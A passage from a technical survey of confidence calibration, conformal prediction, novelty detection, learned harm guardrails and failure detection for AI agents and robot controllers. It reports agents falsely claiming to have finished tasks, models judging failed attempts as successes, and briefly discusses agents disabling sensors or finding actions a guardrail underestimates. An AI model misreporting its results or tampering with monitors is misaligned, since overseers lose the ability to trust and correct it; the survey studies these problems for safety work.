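| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents ranked the tasks slightly better before they saw a patch than afterwards. The differences are not statistically significant, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After it read a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

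The GPT results also show that calibration alone can achieve little. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling, to the predictions made after the attempt, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this rescaling does not reorder the tasks, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. After the correction, the GPT agent is much like model A. A manager could trust its average forecast but would learn almost nothing about which patches to check.

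Telling the reviewer to look for bugs also made the predictions less overconfident. It lowered GPT's confidence about equally on good and bad patches. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's confidence more on the bad ones, and their AUROCs rose to 0.64 and 0.57, although with 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance.

Asking for estimates during the work did not reliably help either. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but a fall did not indicate failure. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful attempts (by 46 percentage points on average) than in failed ones (38 points). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports a similar test of ten models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude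 Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models ranked their attempts significantly better at the end than after the first step.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and made a profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet did not get better at ranking the tasks, so it profited by being more cautious overall.

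An agent that wrongly reports success is a particular problem for a monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps where researchers can check the final state of the database. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, false claims of completion accounted for 75.8% of failures. Other language models that judged these attempts did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.54. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models as controllers of a simulated robot. Every model that failed a task sometimes judged that it had succeeded, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in every trial.

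Training can improve these estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for each stated probability c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when the stated probability is accurate. On simulated household tasks, training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. The AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward.

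Hathidara then found that the agent could recognise, from its first step, many tasks that it was going to fail, but was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts in three environments, the trained confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better in two of them. Part of the apparent foresight may therefore reflect the fact that long-running attempts are likely to be failing. A travel-booking agent with this training might hand difficult trips to a person but give no warning when it makes a mistake on an easy one.

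### Split conformal prediction

Calibration methods adjust confidence to fit past data and do not guarantee how well it will fit new cases. Conformal prediction does give a guarantee, and needs no assumption that the network is good or that its errors follow a normal distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book. The commonest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network that outputs a rudder correction:

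1. Train the network and fix its weights.
2. Collect 999 cases that played no part in training and whose correct values are known.
3. Score each case by the size of the network's error.
4. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new input, give the range of all values within that threshold of the network's output.

If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 degrees and the network outputs 2 degrees, the range is 1.2 to 2.8 degrees. Such a range has at least a 99% probability of containing the correct value. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the network assigned to the true label, and the result is a set of labels instead of a range. The National Academies committee illustrates this with three pictures of a fox squirrel, each with a 99% set of labels that includes the right one.

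The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 old cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The range misses the correct value only if the new score is larger than the 990th smallest old score, meaning its rank is from 991 to 1,000. The chance of this is 10 in 1,000. Ties can only make a miss less likely.

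For n old cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses this rule to bound how far a robot's action departs from an expert's. If the rank is greater than n, the threshold is infinite and the range must include every possible value. A finite 99% range therefore requires at least 99 cases, and one with a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ requires almost a billion. Conformal prediction, like statistical testing, thus needs an impractical number of cases at the error rates that aviation demands.

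The 99% is also an average over the possible sets of 999 cases, but an engineer has only one set. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, so the miss rate in use could be higher than 1%. With continuous scores, the miss rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets.

In the rudder example, every range has the same width. The ranges have the guaranteed coverage but, like model A's confidence, cannot show which outputs are riskier. Lyu and colleagues obtain ranges of different widths by first training a second model to predict how large the deviation might be for each action. The conformal step then adds the same correction to every prediction, which provides the coverage but does not change how the actions rank. Only the second model distinguishes risky actions from safe ones, and the theorem does not guarantee that it does so accurately.

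### Coverage where it matters

Ranges with 99% coverage can still miss every case in a dangerous 1% of inputs. Suppose 9 of the 999 calibration cases are landings in fog, and these have the nine largest errors. The 990th smallest error, which sets the width of the ranges, is then the largest error in clear weather. If later landings follow the same pattern, the ranges will contain the correct value for every landing in clear weather and for none in fog, but overall coverage will still be about 99%.

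*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, by Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, shows that no method can guarantee 99% coverage for each individual input without trivially wide ranges, if inputs vary continuously and the guarantee must hold for every distribution. A finite calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question, and the correct value might behave differently in a region around that input so small that no calibration case fell inside it. A method whose guarantee must hold even then cannot rule out any value, so its ranges have infinite expected width.

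Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 99% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least 1% of inputs. Engineers can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99.99%. Even if every miss fell within one such group, the misses would make up at most 1% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better, so the ranges have to be about as wide as those for 99.99% coverage.

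Engineers can guarantee coverage within groups they choose in advance. For example, they can sort the calibration cases into clear weather and fog, and compute a separate threshold for each. The argument from exchangeability then applies within each group, so foggy landings get their own 99% guarantee and probably much wider ranges. Separate thresholds require more data. If 1% of landings are in fog, engineers need about 9,900 landings to collect the minimum of 99 foggy ones. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès later extended such guarantees to groups that overlap, such as fog and crosswind. These methods still give no guarantee for groups that engineers haven't defined.

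### Controllers that change their own inputs

Exchangeability is plausible for unrelated photographs but fails for a controller's inputs, because each action affects the inputs that follow. A slightly wrong rudder correction leaves the aircraft at a slightly different angle, which leads to a different correction, and after a few seconds the aircraft may be in a state that never occurred in the calibration data. If those data came from flights by human pilots, the learned controller will from the start encounter a different mix of states. A warning that hands control to another system also changes the later inputs.

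Choosing among actions also weakens the guarantee. Lyu and colleagues' system generates several candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted deviation. They note that the coverage guarantee applies to a single sampled candidate. An action chosen for its low predicted deviation is not a random sample, and the prediction may be low by mistake. Lyu and colleagues also limit their formal claims to conditions that match the calibration data.

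Engineers can sometimes restore exchangeability by treating a whole flight as one case and using its largest error as the score. If 999 past flights and the next one are exchangeable, then with at least 99% probability, no error in the next flight will exceed the 990th smallest score. The past flights must have used the same controller, warnings and responses as the next one. A software update or a new route can invalidate the result.

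Online conformal methods give up exchangeability and adjust the ranges during operation. Gibbs and Candès introduced a widely used version, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and updates this after every output:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α and γ both at 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0099, which widens the next range. A range that contains the true value raises αₜ by 0.0001, so 99 of them cancel one miss. When αₜ reaches zero, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss. Since αₜ therefore stays within limits, the falls and rises must nearly balance over time, and the share of misses must approach 1%. With these settings and a starting value of 0.01, the share after N outputs is within 100/N of the target. This holds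 for any sequence of inputs, including one that the controller's own actions produce.

For a flight controller with 80 outputs a second, the share of misses would be between 0.9% and 1.1% after about 21 minutes. But this is an average over time, and misses can cluster. During a calm minute with tiny errors, αₜ could climb to 0.5, narrowing the ranges. If a control surface then jammed, the method might miss about 50 times in a row, or for 0.6 seconds, before the range became wide enough. The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 allowed at most 0.25 seconds before it disconnected the network. A larger γ would react faster but make the ranges fluctuate more.

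The update also requires the true value after every output. The National Academies committee notes that a self-driving car predicting the paths of nearby vehicles can observe the true paths within seconds. The travel agent's user, however, may not discover a wrong booking until they are at the airport.

### Complex outputs

Most of these methods deal with a single label or number. The National Academies committee points out that safety-critical applications usually need more, such as the position, surface and volume of a tumour, or the future paths of all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle. Knowing the uncertainty of each part is not enough to work out the uncertainty of the whole. If a car has a 99% range for the path of each of ten road users and the errors are independent, all ten ranges are right about 90% of the time. If the errors tend to occur together, for example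 because rain on the camera affects every prediction, the figure is higher, but the separate ranges are not enough to calculate it.

A common approach is to list all the predicted quantities in one vector and describe their uncertainty with a multivariate normal distribution. The committee considers this often a poor fit. For instance, when another car may turn left or right, a normal distribution is centred between the two paths, where the car is least likely to go. The committee lists two research gaps: a general way to represent uncertainty over complex predictions, and a general way to calibrate a representation once engineers have chosen it. Engineers now seem to need a new representation for each problem, and they calibrate the complicated ones ad hoc.

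## Novel inputs and disagreeing hypotheses

Most calibration methods depend on later inputs resembling the calibration data. Engineers can check this with a monitor that warns when an input is novel, or out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that matters. In a semantic shift, none of the network's possible answers is right, as when a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. In a covariate shift, one of the answers is still right but the input looks different, for example because it is snowing.

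### Novelty and error

A novel input does not always lead to a wrong output, and many wrong outputs come from familiar inputs. A network that steers an aircraft towards a runway using camera pictures might, for example, have been trained only on pictures of daytime approaches in clear weather.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Clear day: the network steers for the runway | Clear day: the network steers for a taxiway beside the runway |
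| Novel input | First snowfall: the network still finds the runway | First snowfall: the network steers for a cleared road |

A perfect novelty detector would warn about both snowy approaches and neither of the clear ones. Its warning about the successful snowy approach would be a false alarm, and it would miss the failure on the clear approach to the taxiway.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct. They argue that engineers should judge a safety monitor by how well it detects inputs outside that scope, and conclude that novelty is the wrong target. Novelty also has no clear boundary, whereas anyone with the labels can identify wrong answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55%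 and 38%, but nobody can say at which step the pictures became novel.

To find out how much a perfect novelty detector would achieve, they simulated one using their knowledge of where each picture came from. They combined each of three familiar datasets with nine novel ones and tested two networks. When the novel pictures belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the networks' errors. It missed more when the novel pictures were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker, and in those tests it also rejected many correct answers.

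These figures depend heavily on what share of the test pictures are novel. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every novel one. If half of the inputs are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 95% of the errors. If 1% are novel, which is more realistic for a system in service, the detector catches only 17%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently as novelty detectors than as error detectors, so a company that chose one by its novelty score could pick the wrong one. Fixing this takes little work, because the same monitors can serve either purpose and researchers only need to score them against the network's errors. Aircraft researchers have adopted the distinction between novelty and error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to vision-based landing, and *Mechanistic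 Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the network's output normally relies on are missing.

### Distance, density and disagreement

Real novelty detectors are far from perfect. Many of them measure the distance between an input and the training data, usually in terms of features, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For features z, a class average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

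(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the monitor uses the smallest value over all classes. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 counts as a distance of 5 in the first feature but only 0.5 in the second.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this goes wrong. One is that the features may not contain the relevant difference. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC, here the chance that a random novel picture scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537. Training had never required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

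Irrelevant features can also hide the relevant one. A monitor that checks only one feature can easily detect a deviation of 5 standard deviations in it. With 512 independent, normally distributed features, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32. The unusual feature adds about 25, which is less than one standard deviation. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular novel dataset from the familiar one, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, and engineers cannot choose them without examples of the novelty.

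Density scores treat an input as novel if a statistical model of the training inputs gives it a low probability density. This ignores where novel inputs are likely to be. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution. Yet if both kinds of input are equally common, 2 is about 7 times as likely to be novel as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as novel. Even a perfect model of the familiar density therefore gives an AUROC of 0.86, whereas treating larger numbers as more novel gives 0.92. In an experiment with image features, the researchers found that detection steadily improved as they made the density model fit the familiar data worse.

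Other detectors treat an input as novel when the network's confidence is low or the members of an ensemble disagree. Both signals concern which familiar label is right, and a network can assign high confidence to a label for a novel input or low confidence to one for a familiar input. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures and found that, on average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of novel pictures. Another problem is that estimates of ignorance shrink as familiar data accumulate. When the researchers gave a Bayesian last layer more training data, it became worse at detecting novelty and approached the performance of a network with no estimate of ignorance.

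Training on examples of novel inputs helps if later novel inputs are similar to them. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure trains a network to give low-confidence predictions for a varied set of unfamiliar pictures. It improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. A controller should handle such inputs rather than reject them. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Even so, no detector using the features of the largest network they tested could remove an error of over 5% on a difficult dataset.

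### When a detector can be learned

These results leave open whether a better algorithm could solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what an algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration, an algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow.

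If the familiar and novel inputs can come from any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a hazy picture sometimes comes from a familiar approach and sometimes from a novel one. The best rule raises a warning if the novel source is more common and accepts the picture otherwise. The training data contain only familiar approaches, so no amount of training data can show whether warning or accepting is better.

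Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs meet this condition, but the result is of little practical use because a greyscale picture of only 100 pixels can take about 10²⁴¹ values. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

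Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and add positive ones. Without further assumptions, detection can remain unlearnable even if the algorithm may choose any rule and the amount of data it needs may vary from case to case. Any finite training set has gaps, and an input that falls in a gap could be novel or just a familiar kind that the set happened to miss.

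If every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input, the detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and raise a warning for all others. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of measurements in each input. A region 10τ wide in every direction contains 10⁵ cells of width τ for five measurements and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for distributions whose densities vary smoothly.

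They think it plausible that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties of this kind. A safety case would have to show that the controller's surroundings have the same properties. It is doubtful that they do when a small difference in the image changes the correct output, as when a painted cross marks a runway as closed.

### Novelty that nobody foresaw

Engineers need examples of novel inputs to measure how often a detector misses them. The National Academies committee points out that designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's surroundings. A test set therefore contains the kinds of novelty that someone anticipated, and the detector may do worse on other kinds.

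*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers preparing a safety case can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on familiar data and compare detectors on chosen novel datasets, but have no sound basis for claiming an absolute detection rate. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is novel and that the network fails on all of these. To keep missed failures from this source below 10⁻⁹ per input, the detector must catch more than 99.999% of the novel inputs, and no collection of foreseen examples can establish that rate.

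Simple checks on known limits are easier to justify. The paper gives the example of a component designed for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses are in vehicles outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of these, the safety case can include a detection rate of 49.5% for all out-of-scope uses, counting none of the other half as detected.

### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

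Engineers can also ask whether the data so far determine the right output, whether or not the input is novel. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a talk from 2016, describes a classifier whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. A rule that counts wild cats as cats fits these pictures as well as a rule that does not. Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of recognising such cases, so that the system can consult a person instead of guessing.

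*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a strict version of this idea, called KWIK learning. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or request help, in which case it receives information about the right answer. Every answer must be correct or within a set margin of error, and the number of requests must stay below a bound. The inputs need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution, which suits a controller because its actions affect its later inputs.

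In the simplest case, there are N hypotheses about the right output, one of which is true, and every request for help reveals the right output exactly. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far. If all the hypotheses on the list agree on the output for a new input, the learner uses that output. Otherwise it requests help and removes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

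This learner never acts wrongly. The true hypothesis always fits the answers, so it stays on the list, and any output on which the whole list agrees must be correct. The learner also makes at most N − 1 requests for help. It requests help only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so every answer removes at least one of them. After N − 1 removals, only the true hypothesis is left, so the learner makes no more requests.

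For example, a travel agent might consider three hypotheses about what its user wants: the cheapest flight, the cheapest non-stop flight, or the cheapest flight that arrives before noon. In fact she wants the cheapest non-stop flight.

| Trip | Cheapest | Cheapest non-stop | Cheapest before noon | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight A | Flight A | Flight A | The agent books A |
| 2 | Flight B | Flight B | Flight C | The user chooses B, which rules out "before noon" |
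| 3 | Flight D | Flight E | (ruled out) | The user chooses E, which rules out "cheapest" |
| 4 | (ruled out) | Flight F | (ruled out) | The agent books F |

The agent needs two requests, the maximum for three hypotheses, and makes no wrong bookings. On the first trip, it can act safely without having identified which hypothesis is true.

Some infinite sets of hypotheses also limit how many times the learner needs to request help. If the right output is a weighted sum of d known quantities, as in a sigma-pi network, and there is no noise, the learner needs at most d requests. When a new input's list of quantities is a linear combination of lists the learner has already asked about, the right output is the same combination of the earlier answers. The learner requests help only for other inputs, and there can be at most d of these requests because at most d lists of d numbers can be linearly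 independent. With noise, a single answer may not rule out any hypothesis. MIRI describes a version in which the right output is a probability and each request reveals only one yes or no. The learner can still succeed with high probability if the hypotheses form a small finite set or a linear family with few dimensions.

The bound of N − 1 is useful only if N is small. A network with just 1,000 weights that can each take two values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) also notes that storing every remaining hypothesis can take an exponential amount of memory.

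Allowing mistakes makes the task much easier. Suppose a learner has 1,000 hypotheses about a yes-or-no output. It always follows the majority, then sees the right answer. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes and never requests help. The strict learner makes no mistakes but may need 999 requests. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses compromises between these extremes. Nine mistakes may be acceptable in a booking system if they save a traveller hundreds of questions, but that many wrong rudder commands could be fatal.

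### An imitator that requests help

A Bayesian learner gives the hypotheses different weights, so it can ignore very improbable ones without waiting for the data to contradict them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this to a system that imitates a human demonstrator. The system starts with a prior weight for each possible model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.

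At each step, the imitator considers the models with the highest weights. A setting α determines how many it includes, and a smaller α includes more. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and requests help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the demonstrator braking, and the rest to the demonstrator continuing. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, continues with probability 0.1 and asks the demonstrator for help with probability 0.3.

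Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a request falls towards zero over time and that the imitator's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's. They also prove an upper bound on the probability of an event with the imitator in control, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. For example, if a careful pilot would almost never stall the aircraft, the theorem limits the chance that the imitator will stall it. The theorem doesn't cover dangers that the demonstrator would also cause.

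Earlier theory assumed that the learner could restart after a failure. The new theorems need no restarts and assume nothing about the environment. They require only that the models include the demonstrator's true way of choosing actions and can be listed one after another.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency, where an employee who intuitively understands three fussy clients decides what kinds of restaurant to recommend. The imitator considers about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged 487 requests per run, about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The true model was among the half million by design, so the simulation shows how the method behaves when its main assumption holds.

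### Bounding the probability of harm

Imitating a demonstrator doesn't help if nobody can do the task well. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for an agent that chooses its own actions. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It blocks the action if a cautious estimate of this probability exceeds a threshold.

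Suppose that three theories remain after the data so far:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.2 | 0.01998 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

The weighted average is about 2%, so a guardrail that compared this average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. But if B is true, the probability of harm is 20%. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. One of their rules picks the theory with the highest product in the last column, here B, and uses its 20% estimate. They prove that this rule eventually stops underestimating harm if the observations are independent and the true theory is among those considered, but the theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

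A second rule does not require independent observations, so it also applies to an agent that affects its own data. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all others at least as probable. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. With α at 0.01, A and B are plausible and the estimate is 20%. With α just below 0.0001, C is also plausible and the estimate is 90%.

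By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low, at any step or for any action. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight does not grow on average when that theory generates the data. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. As long as its weight stays above that level, the true theory counts as plausible, so the highest estimate among the plausible theories is at least as high as its own.

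Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. The agent's goal is to get high payouts, which conflicts with safety. With 1,024 theories of equal prior weight, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail was so cautious that it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With middling values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

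The threshold matters as much as the estimate. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. Over the 25 steps of a game, a 10% risk at each step gives a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep that chance below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04%.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in 2025 to develop this line of work. It plans to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate were too high.

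### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Suppose the travel agent's user also refuses to fly at night, which none of the three hypotheses includes. If flight A leaves at 2 a.m., the hypotheses still agree on it, and the agent books it without asking. MIRI objects more generally that the real universe will not be among a system's hypotheses, because the system must be able to store them.

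One reply is to consider a much larger set, and Cohen and colleagues suggest the set of all programs that compute their output in linear time (proportional to the length of the history). Such programs can imitate a very wide range of behaviour, and they can be listed one by one, as the theorems require. Another reply is to require less of the system's prior. Under MIRI's proposed "grain of truth" assumption, the prior may be wrong, but it must give every possibility at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the correct prior would give it.

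Bengio and colleagues observe that, when the data are independent and no available theory is true, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness is averaged over all the data, so, as with coverage, the closest theory can still be badly wrong about landings in fog. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the assumption and guarantees only that the learner's total loss will not be much higher than that of the best available rule, so the learner may fail without warning if that rule sometimes does.

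The true theory must also have enough prior weight. If each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be even smaller. The guardrail must then account for almost every theory that the data have not virtually ruled out, and some of those will predict harm from nearly everything.

Data can reduce this excess caution. Every observation that is twice as likely under the true theory as under a rival halves the rival's relative weight, so 1,000 such observations cancel a prior disadvantage of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But data from clear weather cannot distinguish between two theories that differ only about fog. The guardrail would keep blocking landings in fog until it received evidence about them. That is the right response if fog is dangerous, but otherwise it needlessly prevents safe landings. Bengio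 and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but they leave open how to limit overcaution.

Harm must be an event to which each theory can assign a probability. For the slot machine, harm is an explosion. For a software agent, Bengio and colleagues hope to start from rules in ordinary language and treat each possible reading of a rule as a separate hypothesis. The guardrail would then stay cautious while the rule's meaning is unclear. They leave producing data about harm to future work, and this is even harder when the designers do not understand the agent's task.

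Records of harm are also ambiguous, because one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well while the sensors work, but their predictions differ if an agent disables a sensor and the harm goes unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues reply that both theories remain plausible with a small enough α. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

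Finally, the estimates cannot be computed exactly, because no computer can update the weights of all short programs, let alone search them for the most pessimistic plausible one before every action. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the calculation, and cite work in which networks learned to sample from similar distributions. The guardrail would then itself be a learned component, with its own errors on novel inputs. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions could also find ones whose risk the network underestimates. The theorems apply only to exact calculations, and Bengio and colleagues list correcting for the network's errors as an unsolved problem.

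## Predicting failure in robot policies

A guardrail or novelty detector checks a single input or action. Engineers also need to know whether a robot's whole attempt at a task is going to fail.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned controller that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "close the drawer". It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motions. The robot carries out part or all of the chunk, and the policy then computes a new one from fresh images. Developers start with large models pre-trained on pictures and text, then train them further on demonstrations of many robot tasks. Gu, Ju and colleagues report in *SAFE* (2025) that such policies succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training, but only 30–60% at new ones.

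An attempt can succeed despite an odd action, and it can fail even when the actions look ordinary. A robot that misses a cup can try again, and a policy may change its plan halfway because there are several good ways to do the task. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows a simulated robot that picks up a bowl correctly but sets it down where the plate used to be. Gu and colleagues show policies that miss a grasp and then make the placing motion without holding the object.

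Failure detectors compute a score throughout each attempt, or run, and warn when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers then compare the warnings with the outcome of the run. A warning at any step counts as a warning for the whole run, so a threshold that rarely causes false alarms on single steps can still cause them in many runs. If a detector gave false alarms on 1% of steps, independently of each other, 63% of successful 100-step runs would contain at least one.

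### Learning from failed runs

Gu and colleagues train a small network, called SAFE, on recorded successful and failed runs. SAFE is a kind of probe because its inputs are the policy's internal features, taken from the last layer before the policy converts them into motions. One version scores each step from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores over the run. Another is an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps. Both have only one or two layers and add less than a millisecond to each decision.

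The training data show whether each run succeeded or failed, but not when a failed run went wrong. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run, even the steps before any mistake, and down at every step of a successful one. The score can therefore reflect how hard the task or starting scene is, as well as how the robot is doing.

Scores tend to change during a normal run, so SAFE uses a threshold that also varies over time. It sets this threshold with a form of conformal prediction that treats each run as one case. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful runs plus a margin just wide enough that all but a chosen share α of successful runs stay below the threshold from start to finish. If a new successful run is exchangeable with these, its chance of a false alarm is at most α.

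In simulation, the researchers ran three policies on LIBERO-10, a set of ten household tasks, with 50 runs per task. They ran another version of one of these policies on SimplerEnv, with 100 runs on each of eight tasks. They also ran a policy on a real arm, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. In each setting they trained the detector on some tasks and held out others. The table gives the AUROC for the version of the detector that adds up its scores. AUROC here is the chance that a random failed run has a higher peak score than a random successful one. The last column shows the best result from up to 17 other methods, picked separately for each row.

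| Policy and setting | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In simulation, SAFE averaged 0.78 on unseen tasks, against 0.74 for the best single alternative. That alternative stores features from earlier runs and checks whether new features are closer to those from successes or failures, without training a network. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it did better than the version of SAFE in the table.

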